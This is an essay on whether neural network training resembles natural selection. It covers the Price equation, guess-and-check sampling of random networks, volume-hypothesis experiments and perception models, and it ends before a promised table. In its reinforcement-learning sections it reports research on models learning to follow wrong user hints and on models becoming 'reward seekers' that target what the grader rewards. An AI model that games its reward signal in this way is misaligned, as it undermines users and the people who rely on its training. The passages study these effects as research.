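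The equivalence also has conditions that no real species meets. Mutations have to be tiny and equally likely in every direction. The genome has to be a fixed list of continuously variable numbers, whereas DNA is a sequence written in four letters. The standard of fitness has to stay the same, though in nature it changes whenever a predator or a competitor does. The simplest proofs assume one parent at a time and no mixing of genes. The randomness differs too, since a mutation perturbs all the parameters equally, while the randomness in ordinary training comes mostly from which examples are in each batch. So gradient descent is equivalent, on average, to a very simplified form of natural selection.

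### One equation for both

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a more general comparison. He starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970 for how the average of a trait changes in a population. If $\theta$ is the trait and $w$ is the factor by which each type grows or shrinks as a share of the population, then

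$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

The covariance term measures change that happens because some types become more common, while the other term measures change in the types themselves. For example, suppose half of a population of networks has $x = 2.9$ and half has $x = 3.1$, and selection changes the shares to 60 and 40 percent. The average falls from 3 to 2.98. No network has changed, so the covariance term accounts for the whole fall of 0.02.

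Frank rewrites the covariance as the slope of $w$ against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, which in the example is −2 times 0.01. As a population clusters more tightly around its average, the slope approaches a gradient. This lets Frank describe natural selection, Newton's method, gradient descent and the training method Adam with a single formula.

This gives only limited support to the case for likeness, because any change in an average can be divided this way, whatever caused it. Frank himself says that his law is a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis. Suppose gradient descent moves a single network from 3 to 2.98. A single network has no variation, so the covariance is zero and the whole change falls under the other term, which biologists use for changes not caused by selection among types. Frank gets from populations to single networks by letting the variance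 shrink towards zero and replacing it with another quantity, such as a fixed step size. The mathematics is fine, but the variance he replaces was the variation among competitors, and whether training needs any competitors is the question in dispute.

Biologists have also borrowed from machine learning. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) analyse selection as a learning algorithm. They measure its inefficiency by "regret", which reflects how much fitness a lineage loses because it is still acquiring information about its surroundings. They prove limits on how efficiently selection can gain information, and their results agree with experiments on the bacterium *E. coli*. This information is about conditions the population has already lived through, much as a low training loss reflects only the training examples.

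### Which differences matter

Van Fraassen's argument requires very little from biology, only a process that responds to predictive failure and doesn't respond to truth in any other way. We should expect whatever such a process produces to predict accurately. Several of the obvious differences between evolution and training don't affect this argument.

Training changes one network, while evolution and science sort through many candidates. "The bad ones are gone" is therefore a poor description of a training run, unless the bad ones are the network's own earlier states. Engineers do often train several networks and keep the best, but even the worst of them usually works far better than an untrained network. The difference between training and selection changes the kind of explanation we have, though it doesn't make a low loss any more surprising. Van Fraassen's explanation is about a whole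 population of theories, while the explanation from gradient descent is about one network.

Mutations in nature are blind, meaning that useful ones are no more likely to occur because they would be useful. Gradient steps aren't blind, since each is calculated to reduce the loss. But scientists don't propose theories at random either, so van Fraassen's selectionist explanation of their success can't depend on blindness. Gradient descent calculates the direction of each step from the same labelled examples that someone would use to filter finished networks. It therefore reaches a low loss much faster than filtering would, but adds no information about hospitals the examples don't cover.

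The direction does affect which network comes out. Gradient descent makes small moves from its starting point, and a network with an excellent loss on the far side of a high ridge might as well not exist. The candidate pool is therefore not the set of all networks with a low loss. It depends on the starting point and on the shape of the loss along the way, and a realist could argue that these favour networks that respond to real properties. (Comparing trained networks with networks found by pure filtering is one way to check.)

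Gradient descent also assigns credit to every parameter separately. An animal lives or dies as a whole, so a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Useless changes also survive alongside useful ones when engineers mutate a network. If they mutate a million parameters at once, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the network moves a distance of about $1{,}000\,\sigma$. A mutant that survives is on average only about $0.8\,\sigma$ further downhill, so nearly all of the change is irrelevant to the loss. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every parameter with about as much computation as a few runs of the network, and it doesn't change parameters that make no difference to the loss.

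In gradient descent, an engineer can say how much each parameter contributed to lowering the loss at each step. Van Fraassen's argument doesn't depend on this, since it concerns whole theories. It matters more to realists who say that a false theory owes its success to a true part, because nobody can rerun the history of astronomy with one part of Ptolemy's system changed. But the engineer learns only that the parameter was useful, and the realist wants to know whether it was useful because it corresponded to something in the world.

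The loss is also independent of survival, so Musgrave's charge of near-tautology doesn't apply. Anyone can calculate a network's loss without knowing whether engineers kept the network, and training sometimes fails to lower it. Saying that a network has a low loss because training lowers the loss is therefore informative, if not very deep. In this respect training resembles van Fraassen's account of science more than biology. The loss is also less relative than success in Wray's sense, because a network's loss on a given set of images doesn't depend on how good the rival networks are. Programs that learn games by playing against copies of themselves are an exception, since their opponents improve as they do.

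Networks don't have offspring or mix their genes, but neither do theories, except in a loose sense, so van Fraassen's explanation doesn't require reproduction. The mutation rule needs only a single lineage, and its result can also hold when genes mix. If mutations are tiny, their effects add up, and the whole population interbreeds, selection still moves the average downhill.

The absence of generations does limit the comparison with biological evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals in one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, and that all of this learning is lost when they die. Only a slight change in the balance of traits carries over, whereas training keeps the result of every step. Steven Byrnes, answering a question by CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, thinks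 that evolution mostly produces an algorithm that animals use to learn during their lives. Other researchers give learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, gradient descent is less like the evolution of mice than like one mouse learning to run sooner after it escapes from a cat.

### Sober, Neander and the individual mouse

Philosophers of biology also disagree about whether selection can explain an individual's traits. In 1984 Elliott Sober argued that it can't. He imagined a room that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why a particular child does, which depends on her lessons. Lipton's red-haired club works the same way, and Sober thought natural selection does too. It explains why running from cats is common among mice, but an individual mouse runs because of its genes and development.

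Karen Neander replied that Sober had left out the cumulative side of selection. Suppose a million mice are born in each generation, and a good escape reflex requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. Suppose also that the first mutation is slightly useful by itself. If only one newborn mouse inherits the first mutation, the chance that it also gets the second is one in a million. If selection has already spread the first mutation to every mouse, we should expect about one mouse with both in every generation. By spreading the first mutation, selection made it far more likely that a mouse with the reflex would be born, rather than only sorting through mice that already had it.

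Sober accepted that selection can help explain why there are mice with the reflex, but denied that it explains why this mouse has it. Given its parents and the mutations at its birth, this mouse was always going to have the reflex, and if selection had gone differently, other mice would have been born instead. His reply relies on the idea that an individual couldn't have had different parents, and philosophers still disagree about whether this idea settles the question.

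This difficulty doesn't arise for a neural network, because the same network exists before and after training. The hospital classifier began with random parameters and no useful feature for metastasis, and it gained one during training. We can therefore explain why this particular network has the feature. A long series of steps, most of which lowered the loss, produced it. Sober could accept that explanation, because gradient descent is much more like the lessons that taught the children in his example to read than like the entrance test.

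The missing-explanation objection is weaker against training than against van Fraassen's account of science, because training improves the model itself. It is like the years of coaching that make someone good at tennis, whereas Wimbledon only selects finalists who are already good.

Some of the objection remains. Coaching explains how a player acquired her serve, but the serve wins points because of its speed and placement. Likewise, a network's training history explains how it acquired its features but not how those features give the right answers. To explain that, we would need to know what the features respond to.

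### A complete history that leaves the next case open

A tiny version of the hospital classifier shows what the history leaves out. It gives each slide a score of

$$a d + b n,$$

where $d$ is 1 if the slide has taken up a lot of dye and $n$ is 1 if the cell nuclei are crowded, and each is otherwise 0. The score should be 1 for a metastatic slide and 0 for a healthy one. In the training slides, heavy dye and crowded nuclei occur in every metastatic slide and in no healthy one. A healthy slide therefore always scores 0, and the loss on a metastatic slide is $(a + b - 1)^2$.

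If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, the slope is −2 for each, so gradient descent raises them by equal amounts until each is 0.5 and the loss is zero. We therefore know exactly why this network has these values. Yet at a hospital that uses less dye, the network can't distinguish a metastatic slide from a healthy slide that a technician has left in the dye too long, because both score 0.5.

Any values of $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 fit the training slides equally well. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the classifier would have been right at both hospitals, and with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, it would have been wrong about every slide on which dye and nuclei disagreed. One lineage of random mutants might end at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ and rank the metastatic slide above the over-dyed one, while another might end at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ and rank them the wrong way round. Gradient descent finds the average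 of these two networks, $a = b = 0.5$, but all three behave differently on the new slides.

Cumulative modification thus answers Leplin's question about how this individual came to be good at what it was trained on, but it doesn't answer Lipton's question about future success. Adding a slide with crowded nuclei and little dye to the training data would push $b$ up and $a$ down. That would help at the second hospital, but the improvement would come from the change in data, since the training method would be the same.

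### Selection among behaviours

Reinforcement learning is a closer match to van Fraassen's picture. A system makes attempts at a task and receives a numerical reward for each one, and training makes the more highly rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The model produces many candidates before the grader scores any of them, and most may fail. However, the candidates are answers rather than networks, and training still changes their probabilities by gradient descent on a single network.

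Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that Price's equation applies directly to this process. They treat every pair of a question and an answer as a member of a population. The factor by which training changes a pair's probability, $\omega$, plays the part of fitness. If we can read a trait off the answer itself, the answer has that trait no matter which version of the model wrote it. The second term in Price's equation is then zero, and the covariance covers the whole change in the trait's average level $T$:

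$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ measures how much of the trait an answer has. For a single classifier the covariance was the term that vanished.

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user, and the grader rewards only correct answers. One round of training makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely as before and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely.

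| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 30% | 36% |
| Correct, disagrees with the hint | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees with the hint | 40% | 32% |

Agreement with the hint rises from 40 to 44 percent, although the grader did not use the hint. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

They tested it on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints that were correct between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers to each. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The covariance closely matched the measured change.

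The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation is true by definition and the calculation uses the model's probabilities from both before and after the update. The equation accounts for a change but can't forecast it. "Hitchhiking" is also a slightly misleading word for this result. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time is twice as good as guessing, so the habit itself earned reward, and it stopped being useful when the hints got worse.

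*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning starts and how much reward it earns compared with the alternatives. If a fraction $\pi$ of attempts show the behaviour, and $g$ is its advantage in reward, then the logarithm of its odds, $L = \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, changes at a rate of roughly

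$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1 - \pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. The report describes this as similar to the equations of population genetics and finds that it predicts behaviour better than the starting frequency does alone. In the simplest genetic models, though, the log-odds of a favoured gene rise at the same rate whether the gene is common or rare. Here the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for a behaviour in one attempt in a hundred, so the rare behaviour gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly. If no attempt shows the behaviour, it gains nothing at all. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simplified simulation, where a trait that no available answer displayed could not spread, however well it would have gone with reward.

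This brings back the distinction between Sober's entrance test and Neander's cumulative selection. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning often works by selecting among strategies that a language model already learned from its earlier training data. It can also teach the model to use different strategies for different problems, and improving a strategy is sometimes only a secondary source of the gains. To that extent, reinforcement learning explains why the model uses a good strategy, but the earlier training has to explain why a good one was available. The missing-explanation objection therefore regains some force, even though the network itself has changed.

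Reward may also favour good choices without favouring accurate beliefs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but the rule sometimes changes in favour of a hammer. When the rule changed 5 percent of the time, language models that had not yet had reinforcement learning put 22 percent of their bets on the hammer after the key had failed once and 56 percent after it had failed twice, close to the correct probabilities of 21 and 57 percent. After training on outcomes, the models moved towards whichever choice was better. The paper concludes that training made them more decisive but no better at weighing evidence. If the hammer has a 57 percent chance of working, the best policy is to choose it every time, but the model's bets then no longer show that the chance was only 57 percent.

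### Which strategies spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, try to apply these ideas to reinforcement learning. They study why some traits become more common during training, and especially which features of the training make harmful traits more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to let researchers measure these pressures. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

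The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and then doing it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare.

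Training in more environments can favour general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks. If they come from ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has about 100 opportunities to earn reward, while a strategy that works everywhere has 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick has only about ten opportunities, and the general strategy still has 1,000. Any general ability has this advantage, including actually understanding the tasks, so we can't tell from variety alone which general strategy will win.

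The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and some other authority favored a different one. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be correct.

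A model that seeks reward and a model that pursues the intended task can earn the same reward throughout training, and selection by reward explains the success of both equally well. The difference appears in new situations, where agents often pursue goals that nobody intended. Researchers still have no principled way to predict those goals from the training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem by putting agents through more than 100 different training sequences and observing them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in.

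## What happens when networks are filtered and not trained?

Gradient descent fits van Fraassen's story only loosely, because it changes a network instead of choosing among finished ones. A much cruder method, which researchers call "guess and check", fits it almost exactly. This method sets all of a network's parameters at random, discards the network if it mislabels any training example, and repeats until it finds a network that labels them all correctly.

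Nobody adjusts the networks' parameters, so the training examples can affect the outcome only by eliminating candidates. As in the coin-flip contests, any success on held-out data must therefore come partly from the candidate pool.

### Drawing networks until one fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check to question the common belief that networks do well on new data because of special properties of gradient descent. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained only 2 to 32 images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits. They had to be this small because a network that labelled images by coin toss would get 16 right once in 65,536 draws and 32 right once in about 4 billion.

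The networks that survived the filter did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. Fitting the training images did not guarantee this, because a network of this size can fit them all and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues suggested that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more space than those that do badly. They called this the volume hypothesis. If it is right, gradient descent finds good networks mainly because nearly all the networks that fit the training data are good.

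Guess and check does about as well as gradient descent only when the networks being compared have similar losses, according to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Two networks can both label every training image correctly, but if one is only narrowly right, it has a higher loss. Most networks that survive guess and check are only narrowly right, so gradient descent does much better when losses aren't matched.

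Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem, which is that parameters between −1 and 1 are unusually large starting values for gradient descent. They produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero by the time the network classifies all its training images correctly, and the slope becomes so shallow that training practically stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because doubling all the weights in one of LeNet's layers doubles both of the network's outputs and doesn't change which is larger.

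Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 fitting networks for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---:|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, Chiang's starting values | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting values | 96.3% |

Coin-tossing would score 50 percent, so filtering random networks achieves most of the improvement over chance that training does, but the filtered networks make more than four times as many mistakes as trained ones. Peleg and Hein then used networks found by guess and check as starting points for gradient descent. Almost all of them improved, although they already fitted every training image. So the networks that do as well as trained ones must be a small minority of those that fit, at least with so few training images.

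Part of the difference is that the filter only checks whether the network classifies the images correctly, whereas the loss keeps falling as the margin of the correct answers grows. Gradient descent therefore gets more information from the same 16 images.

Thirty-two images is far fewer than anyone uses in practice, and guess and check can't handle many more. With 600 images in ten classes, a network that guessed would label them all correctly once in 10⁶⁰⁰ draws. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated what guess and check would produce without running it. They restricted every parameter to +1 or −1, which makes the pool of possible networks finite, though with about 76,000 parameters it is still enormous. Their program moves through the pool by flipping a few parameters at a time. The more often it has visited a combination of training accuracy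 and test accuracy, the more it is penalized for returning there. The size of the penalty needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination.

They did this for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over a randomly chosen network that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, had found much better support for the volume hypothesis than Peleg and Hein did. But 600 images is still very few, and the parameters of ordinary networks can take many more than two values, so I wouldn't assume that the advantage disappears completely.

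### Wider and deeper pools

Changing a network's architecture changes the pool but not the filter. When Peleg and Hein made the layers wider, random networks were just as likely to fit and the survivors of guess and check did about as well as before, but networks trained by gradient descent improved. When they added layers, survivors became rarer and did worse on new images, while trained networks did worse or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that extra width helps because of gradient descent, and that extra depth hurts because of the pool. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do very well with plenty of data.

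*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports a different answer for a simpler problem, matrix factorization. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information about it, and the "network" is a series of matrices multiplied together to produce the table. The survivors of guess and check get worse as the matrices get wider, until they do no better than chance, but they improve as the series gets longer.

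A table with one missing entry gives the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

A two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and a missing entry in its second. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing entry is 6. Suppose we generate tables by multiplying two very wide random matrices, and keep only those with 1, 2 and 3 in the right places. Each entry is a sum of many random products, and the four entries are almost independent, so the last entry could be nearly anything. If we instead multiply a long series of small random matrices, one direction comes to dominate the product, which makes the rows nearly proportional. Most of the tables we keep will then have a last entry close to 6.

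Both pools go through the same filter. Depth helps here because the right answer has the regularity that deep products tend to have. If the missing entry were 5, the deeper pool would be worse, because its survivors would give the same wrong number. Peleg and Hein's opposite result for depth does not contradict this, because their images had a different sort of regularity and their networks were of a different kind.

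### Why survivors can be right about new cases

Imagine a pool in which one random network in a million gives the right answer for every image, and all the others are wrong about 10 percent of images. Each training image eliminates about a tenth of the remaining bad networks and none of the good ones. After 100 images, about 27 bad networks remain for every good one. After 200, one bad network remains for every 1,400 good ones. Someone who draws networks until one gets all 200 images right will almost certainly end up with a good one, even though good networks are rare in the pool.

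Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this into a general bound for tasks with two possible labels. Let $p$ be the probability that a random network gives the right answer for every example from a certain source, and let $N$ be the number of training examples drawn independently from that source. Then the survivor has an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

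$$N > \frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here is an outline of the proof. Guess and check needs on average at most $1/p$ draws, since by then it should have found a network that is always right. It therefore chooses from roughly $1/p$ networks, all drawn independently of the training examples. A network with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more gets $N$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. When $N is large enough, it is unlikely that any such network among those drawn will pass by luck.

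The table gives the number of training examples that guarantees an error rate below 10 percent with 95 percent probability.

| Chance that a random network is always right | Examples needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 |
| 1 in a million | 249 |
| 1 in a trillion | 387 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,414 |

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the probability that a random network is good, so the filter will still find a good network even when such networks are extremely rare. But the more probable they are, the lower the error guaranteed by a given number of examples. Bad networks correspond to the lucky guessers in Boyce's story about psychics, and extra training examples correspond to extra digits in the number being guessed.

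The bound is useful only if good networks are more common than any particular setting of the parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues show that they are often much more common, because a large network can compute the same function as a small one in many different ways. Suppose a network takes 10 numbers as input and has 50 hidden units, which makes 500 incoming weights and 50 outgoing ones. Each weight has four possible values, one of which is zero. Suppose a network with two hidden units could do the task perfectly. The large network will do the same if two of its units copy the small network and the other 48 have outgoing weights of zero. The 480 incoming weights of those 48 units can then take any of their possible values without changing the output.

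Only 70 of the 550 weights have to be right, so the probability is at least 4⁻⁷⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴². The probability of one particular setting of all 550 weights is far smaller, about 1 in 10³³¹. By the formula above, roughly 1,080 examples are enough, compared with about 7,740 if every weight mattered.

The argument depends on whether a small network could do the task. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the performance of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, a version with an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters, would have to classify every photograph correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists.

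Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep networks whose weights can vary continuously. This was harder because such a weight has no chance of being exactly zero. They had to show that a small network keeps behaving the same way when all its weights change slightly. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tested another theoretical limit in an experiment that used guess and check to collect 1,000 networks that nearly fitted data from a known network. Their errors on new data were consistent with the limit.

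These guarantees cover only new examples from the same source. In the tumour classifier with one weight for dye and one for crowded nuclei, a network that relied entirely on dye would count as always right, because dye and disease went together in every slide from the first hospital. Such networks raise $p$ as much as networks that rely on the nuclei do.

### How rare are trained networks?

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely guess and check would be to produce Pythia 31M, a very small language model with 31 million parameters. Starting from the trained parameters, they moved in many random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's outputs changed noticeably. They used those distances to calculate the size of the region in which networks behave almost identically. Parameters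 set at random would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that region. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The figure rules out making a language model by guess and check, but it doesn't show that the pool has no helpful bias. The bound depends on the logarithm, which is only about 830 million. If a task with two labels had a solution this improbable, about 8 billion examples would guarantee an error rate below 10 percent. Large language models train on far more words than that, but the bound doesn't strictly apply to them, and words in a text are not independent examples. The estimate also covers only near-copies of one trained network, although many quite different networks might have done as well, and the method tends to underestimate the size of regions.

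Comparing the sizes of regions is more informative than measuring any one of them alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images, while still requiring it to fit the training data. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that this pattern depends on the amount of data. They trained networks on 60,000, 6,000 or 600 handwritten digits, and all of the networks fitted the smallest set. For that set, the networks trained on only 600 digits occupied by far the largest regions, but they did worst on new digits. Adding training images shrank their regions faster than the others, until the networks that did well on new digits had the largest regions. Similarly, in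 the imaginary pool, most survivors are bad after 100 images and most are good after 200. The results were less clear for two artificial tasks, including arithmetic with remainders, where the networks that training found did not have the largest regions.

### Passing a severe test and learning nothing

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels perfectly, which shows that a perfect fit can mean little. According to Peleg and Hein, the images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of object.

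Matching random labels for all 50,000 training photographs is, by one standard, a very severe test, because a network that ignored the photographs and guessed would succeed once in 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ tries. Yet the networks that passed with random labels could do no better than guess on new photographs, because the new labels had no connection to the old ones. Like the student's curve, the networks were flexible enough to fit anything.

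Passing the filter does not by itself guarantee that a network will do well on new cases. The networks that fit the real labels and those that fit the random labels came from the same pool and met the same standard, but only the real labels had a pattern that networks in the pool tend to follow.

With partly random labels, the outcome can be in between. Madhow and Wang consider an adversary who changes some training labels, so that every surviving network has to reproduce those errors. If a small network could do the uncorrupted task and few enough labels are corrupted, the survivors are still mostly right about new examples. But the upper bound on their error grows with the number of corrupted labels. For a fixed proportion of corrupted labels, the bound is roughly that proportion times the width of the network, so with a wide network even a small percentage of bad labels makes it too weak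 to guarantee anything.

### Picking the best of many finished models

Selection also happens after training. Researchers train many networks, compare them on a shared test set, and publish or copy the ones that score best. They are using the test images as a filter, even though no network was trained on them. A model's score depends partly on its ability and partly on luck with the particular images in the test set, so picking the highest score favours both.

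For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. When they retested existing models on the new sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Luck can't account for drops of that size if researchers simply picked the best of a fixed set of models. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time will typically score within 0.3 points of its true accuracy. Even the best score among 1,000 equally good models would exceed the true accuracy by only about one point. Researchers who used each score to design their next model could have overfitted the test set more than that, but then the top-ranked models should have lost their lead on the new images. They mostly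 kept it, and improvements on the old test set went with even larger improvements on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models handled this small difference poorly. Years of selection on the same images had mostly favored models with real ability, at least on photographs of that kind.

Luck matters more when the models are close in quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines such a case on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. The paper reports that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

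Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each one's rating has a typical random error of 10 points. The best rating will on average be about 20 points too high. On the usual scale, a model with a real lead of 20 points would win about 53 percent of votes, which can be enough to change places on a crowded leaderboard. If the versions also really differ, by a typical 10 points, the best rating will on average be about 28 points above the mean, and half of that will be luck. One could estimate the luck in a particular case by rating the winning version again with new votes, because the errors in the old rating wouldn't carry over.

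### Why does the pool suit the world?

Filtering explains success on held-out data only in combination with the bias of the pool. Pakman and colleagues prefer to say that the pool favours simple functions, meaning roughly those with a short description. They object that it is "either tautological or ill-defined" to say, as a basic explanation, that networks that do well on new data occupy most of the volume. That claim isn't about the pool alone, because whether a network does well on new data depends on what the new data are. A bias towards simple functions can be checked before choosing any task. As they recount, Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that some functions are many orders of magnitude more likely than others to come from random parameters, and that the likely ones tend to be simple. Mingard and colleagues later weakened this bias by making the random networks more chaotic,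 and the networks then did worse on new data.

No pool of random networks can suit every task. A network can label 16 images with two classes in 65,536 ways, and the probabilities of those labellings add up to 1, so a pool that makes some more likely must make others less likely. The survivors from any pool would be right exactly half the time, averaged over every possible way of labelling new images.

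Handwritten digits happen to suit a pool of simple functions. Changing one pixel of a 7 almost never turns it into a 0, so a pool that favours functions that give similar outputs for similar images will do well. If the task were instead to say whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, changing any pixel would change the right answer, and the same pool would fail no matter how many bad networks one discarded.

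Engineers have some influence over this, since they keep architectures that have worked before. But keeping them helps only if new tasks resemble old ones, and the same is true of the lessons physicists draw from failed formulas.

Earlier training sometimes explains a pool's bias. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the parameters of language models already trained on large amounts of text. They tested thousands of altered copies on a new task, kept the best 50, and let them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of training computation, in areas including mathematics, programming and chemistry. Some of the gain came only from better-formatted answers. Helpful changes were rare in small models and more common in large ones, and a change that helped with one task often hurt performance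 on others.

In a smaller version of the experiment, Gan and Isola made random changes to copies of a small network meant to continue curves, then looked for copies that could continue a straight line. When the network had not been trained, none of the copies came close. After it was trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some got the line right. Random guessing worked because the training had made sensible guesses common among the altered copies.

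That can't be the explanation for LeNet, because Chiang and colleagues drew its parameters without using any images. A realist might suggest that simple functions do well because they resemble the fairly simple processes that produce the images, such as a hand moving a pen. An anti-realist can reply that it is enough for the observable patterns to be simple, whatever produces them. Guess and check can't decide between these answers, because we would expect the same survivors under either.

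## When does selection for usefulness favour accurate representation?

Van Fraassen could leave open what the mouse thinks about the cat, because any thought that makes it run will do. But a mouse also uses the same eyes to find food, a mate and its way home. Researchers have tried to work out mathematically when selection for useful behaviour also favours an accurate picture of the world. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because their assumptions differ.

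### A frog with one task

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose there are eleven levels of salinity, worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 to the frog. The frog sees every pool as either red or green, and must choose between two pools whose levels differ but are otherwise random.

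A code for quantity shows all the fresher pools in one colour and all the saltier ones in the other. The best such code for laying eggs makes salt levels 1 to 3 red and the rest green. A frog that prefers green then gets an average payoff of 12.0, compared with 10.2 if it chooses blindly. A code for payoff can make levels 4 to 8 green and all the others red. This raises the frog's average payoff to 13.9, although the freshest and saltiest pools now look the same.

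The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman calls such codes interfaces, by analogy with a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be far apart on the disk, but the folder is still useful. Representing quantity conflicts with representing payoff because the payoff peaks at an intermediate quantity, as it often does for water, salt or oxygen. If the eggs did better the saltier the water was, one code could represent both.

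### Fitness beats truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, who include Hoffman, made a much more general claim in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They imagine animals competing for territories, each of which produces one of a fixed set of percepts. An animal knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what each state is worth. From the first two it can calculate $P(w \mid x)$, the probability that the world is in state $w$ given percept $x$. They compare two strategies that both use these probabilities:

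- *Truth* finds the single most probable state for each percept on offer, and chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- *Fitness-only* chooses the percept with the highest expected payoff, $F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x)$, where $f(w)$ is the payoff of state $w$.

Their example has three foods and two percepts, which we can call sweet and sour. The table restates their probabilities as the number of times each combination would occur in 28 meals.

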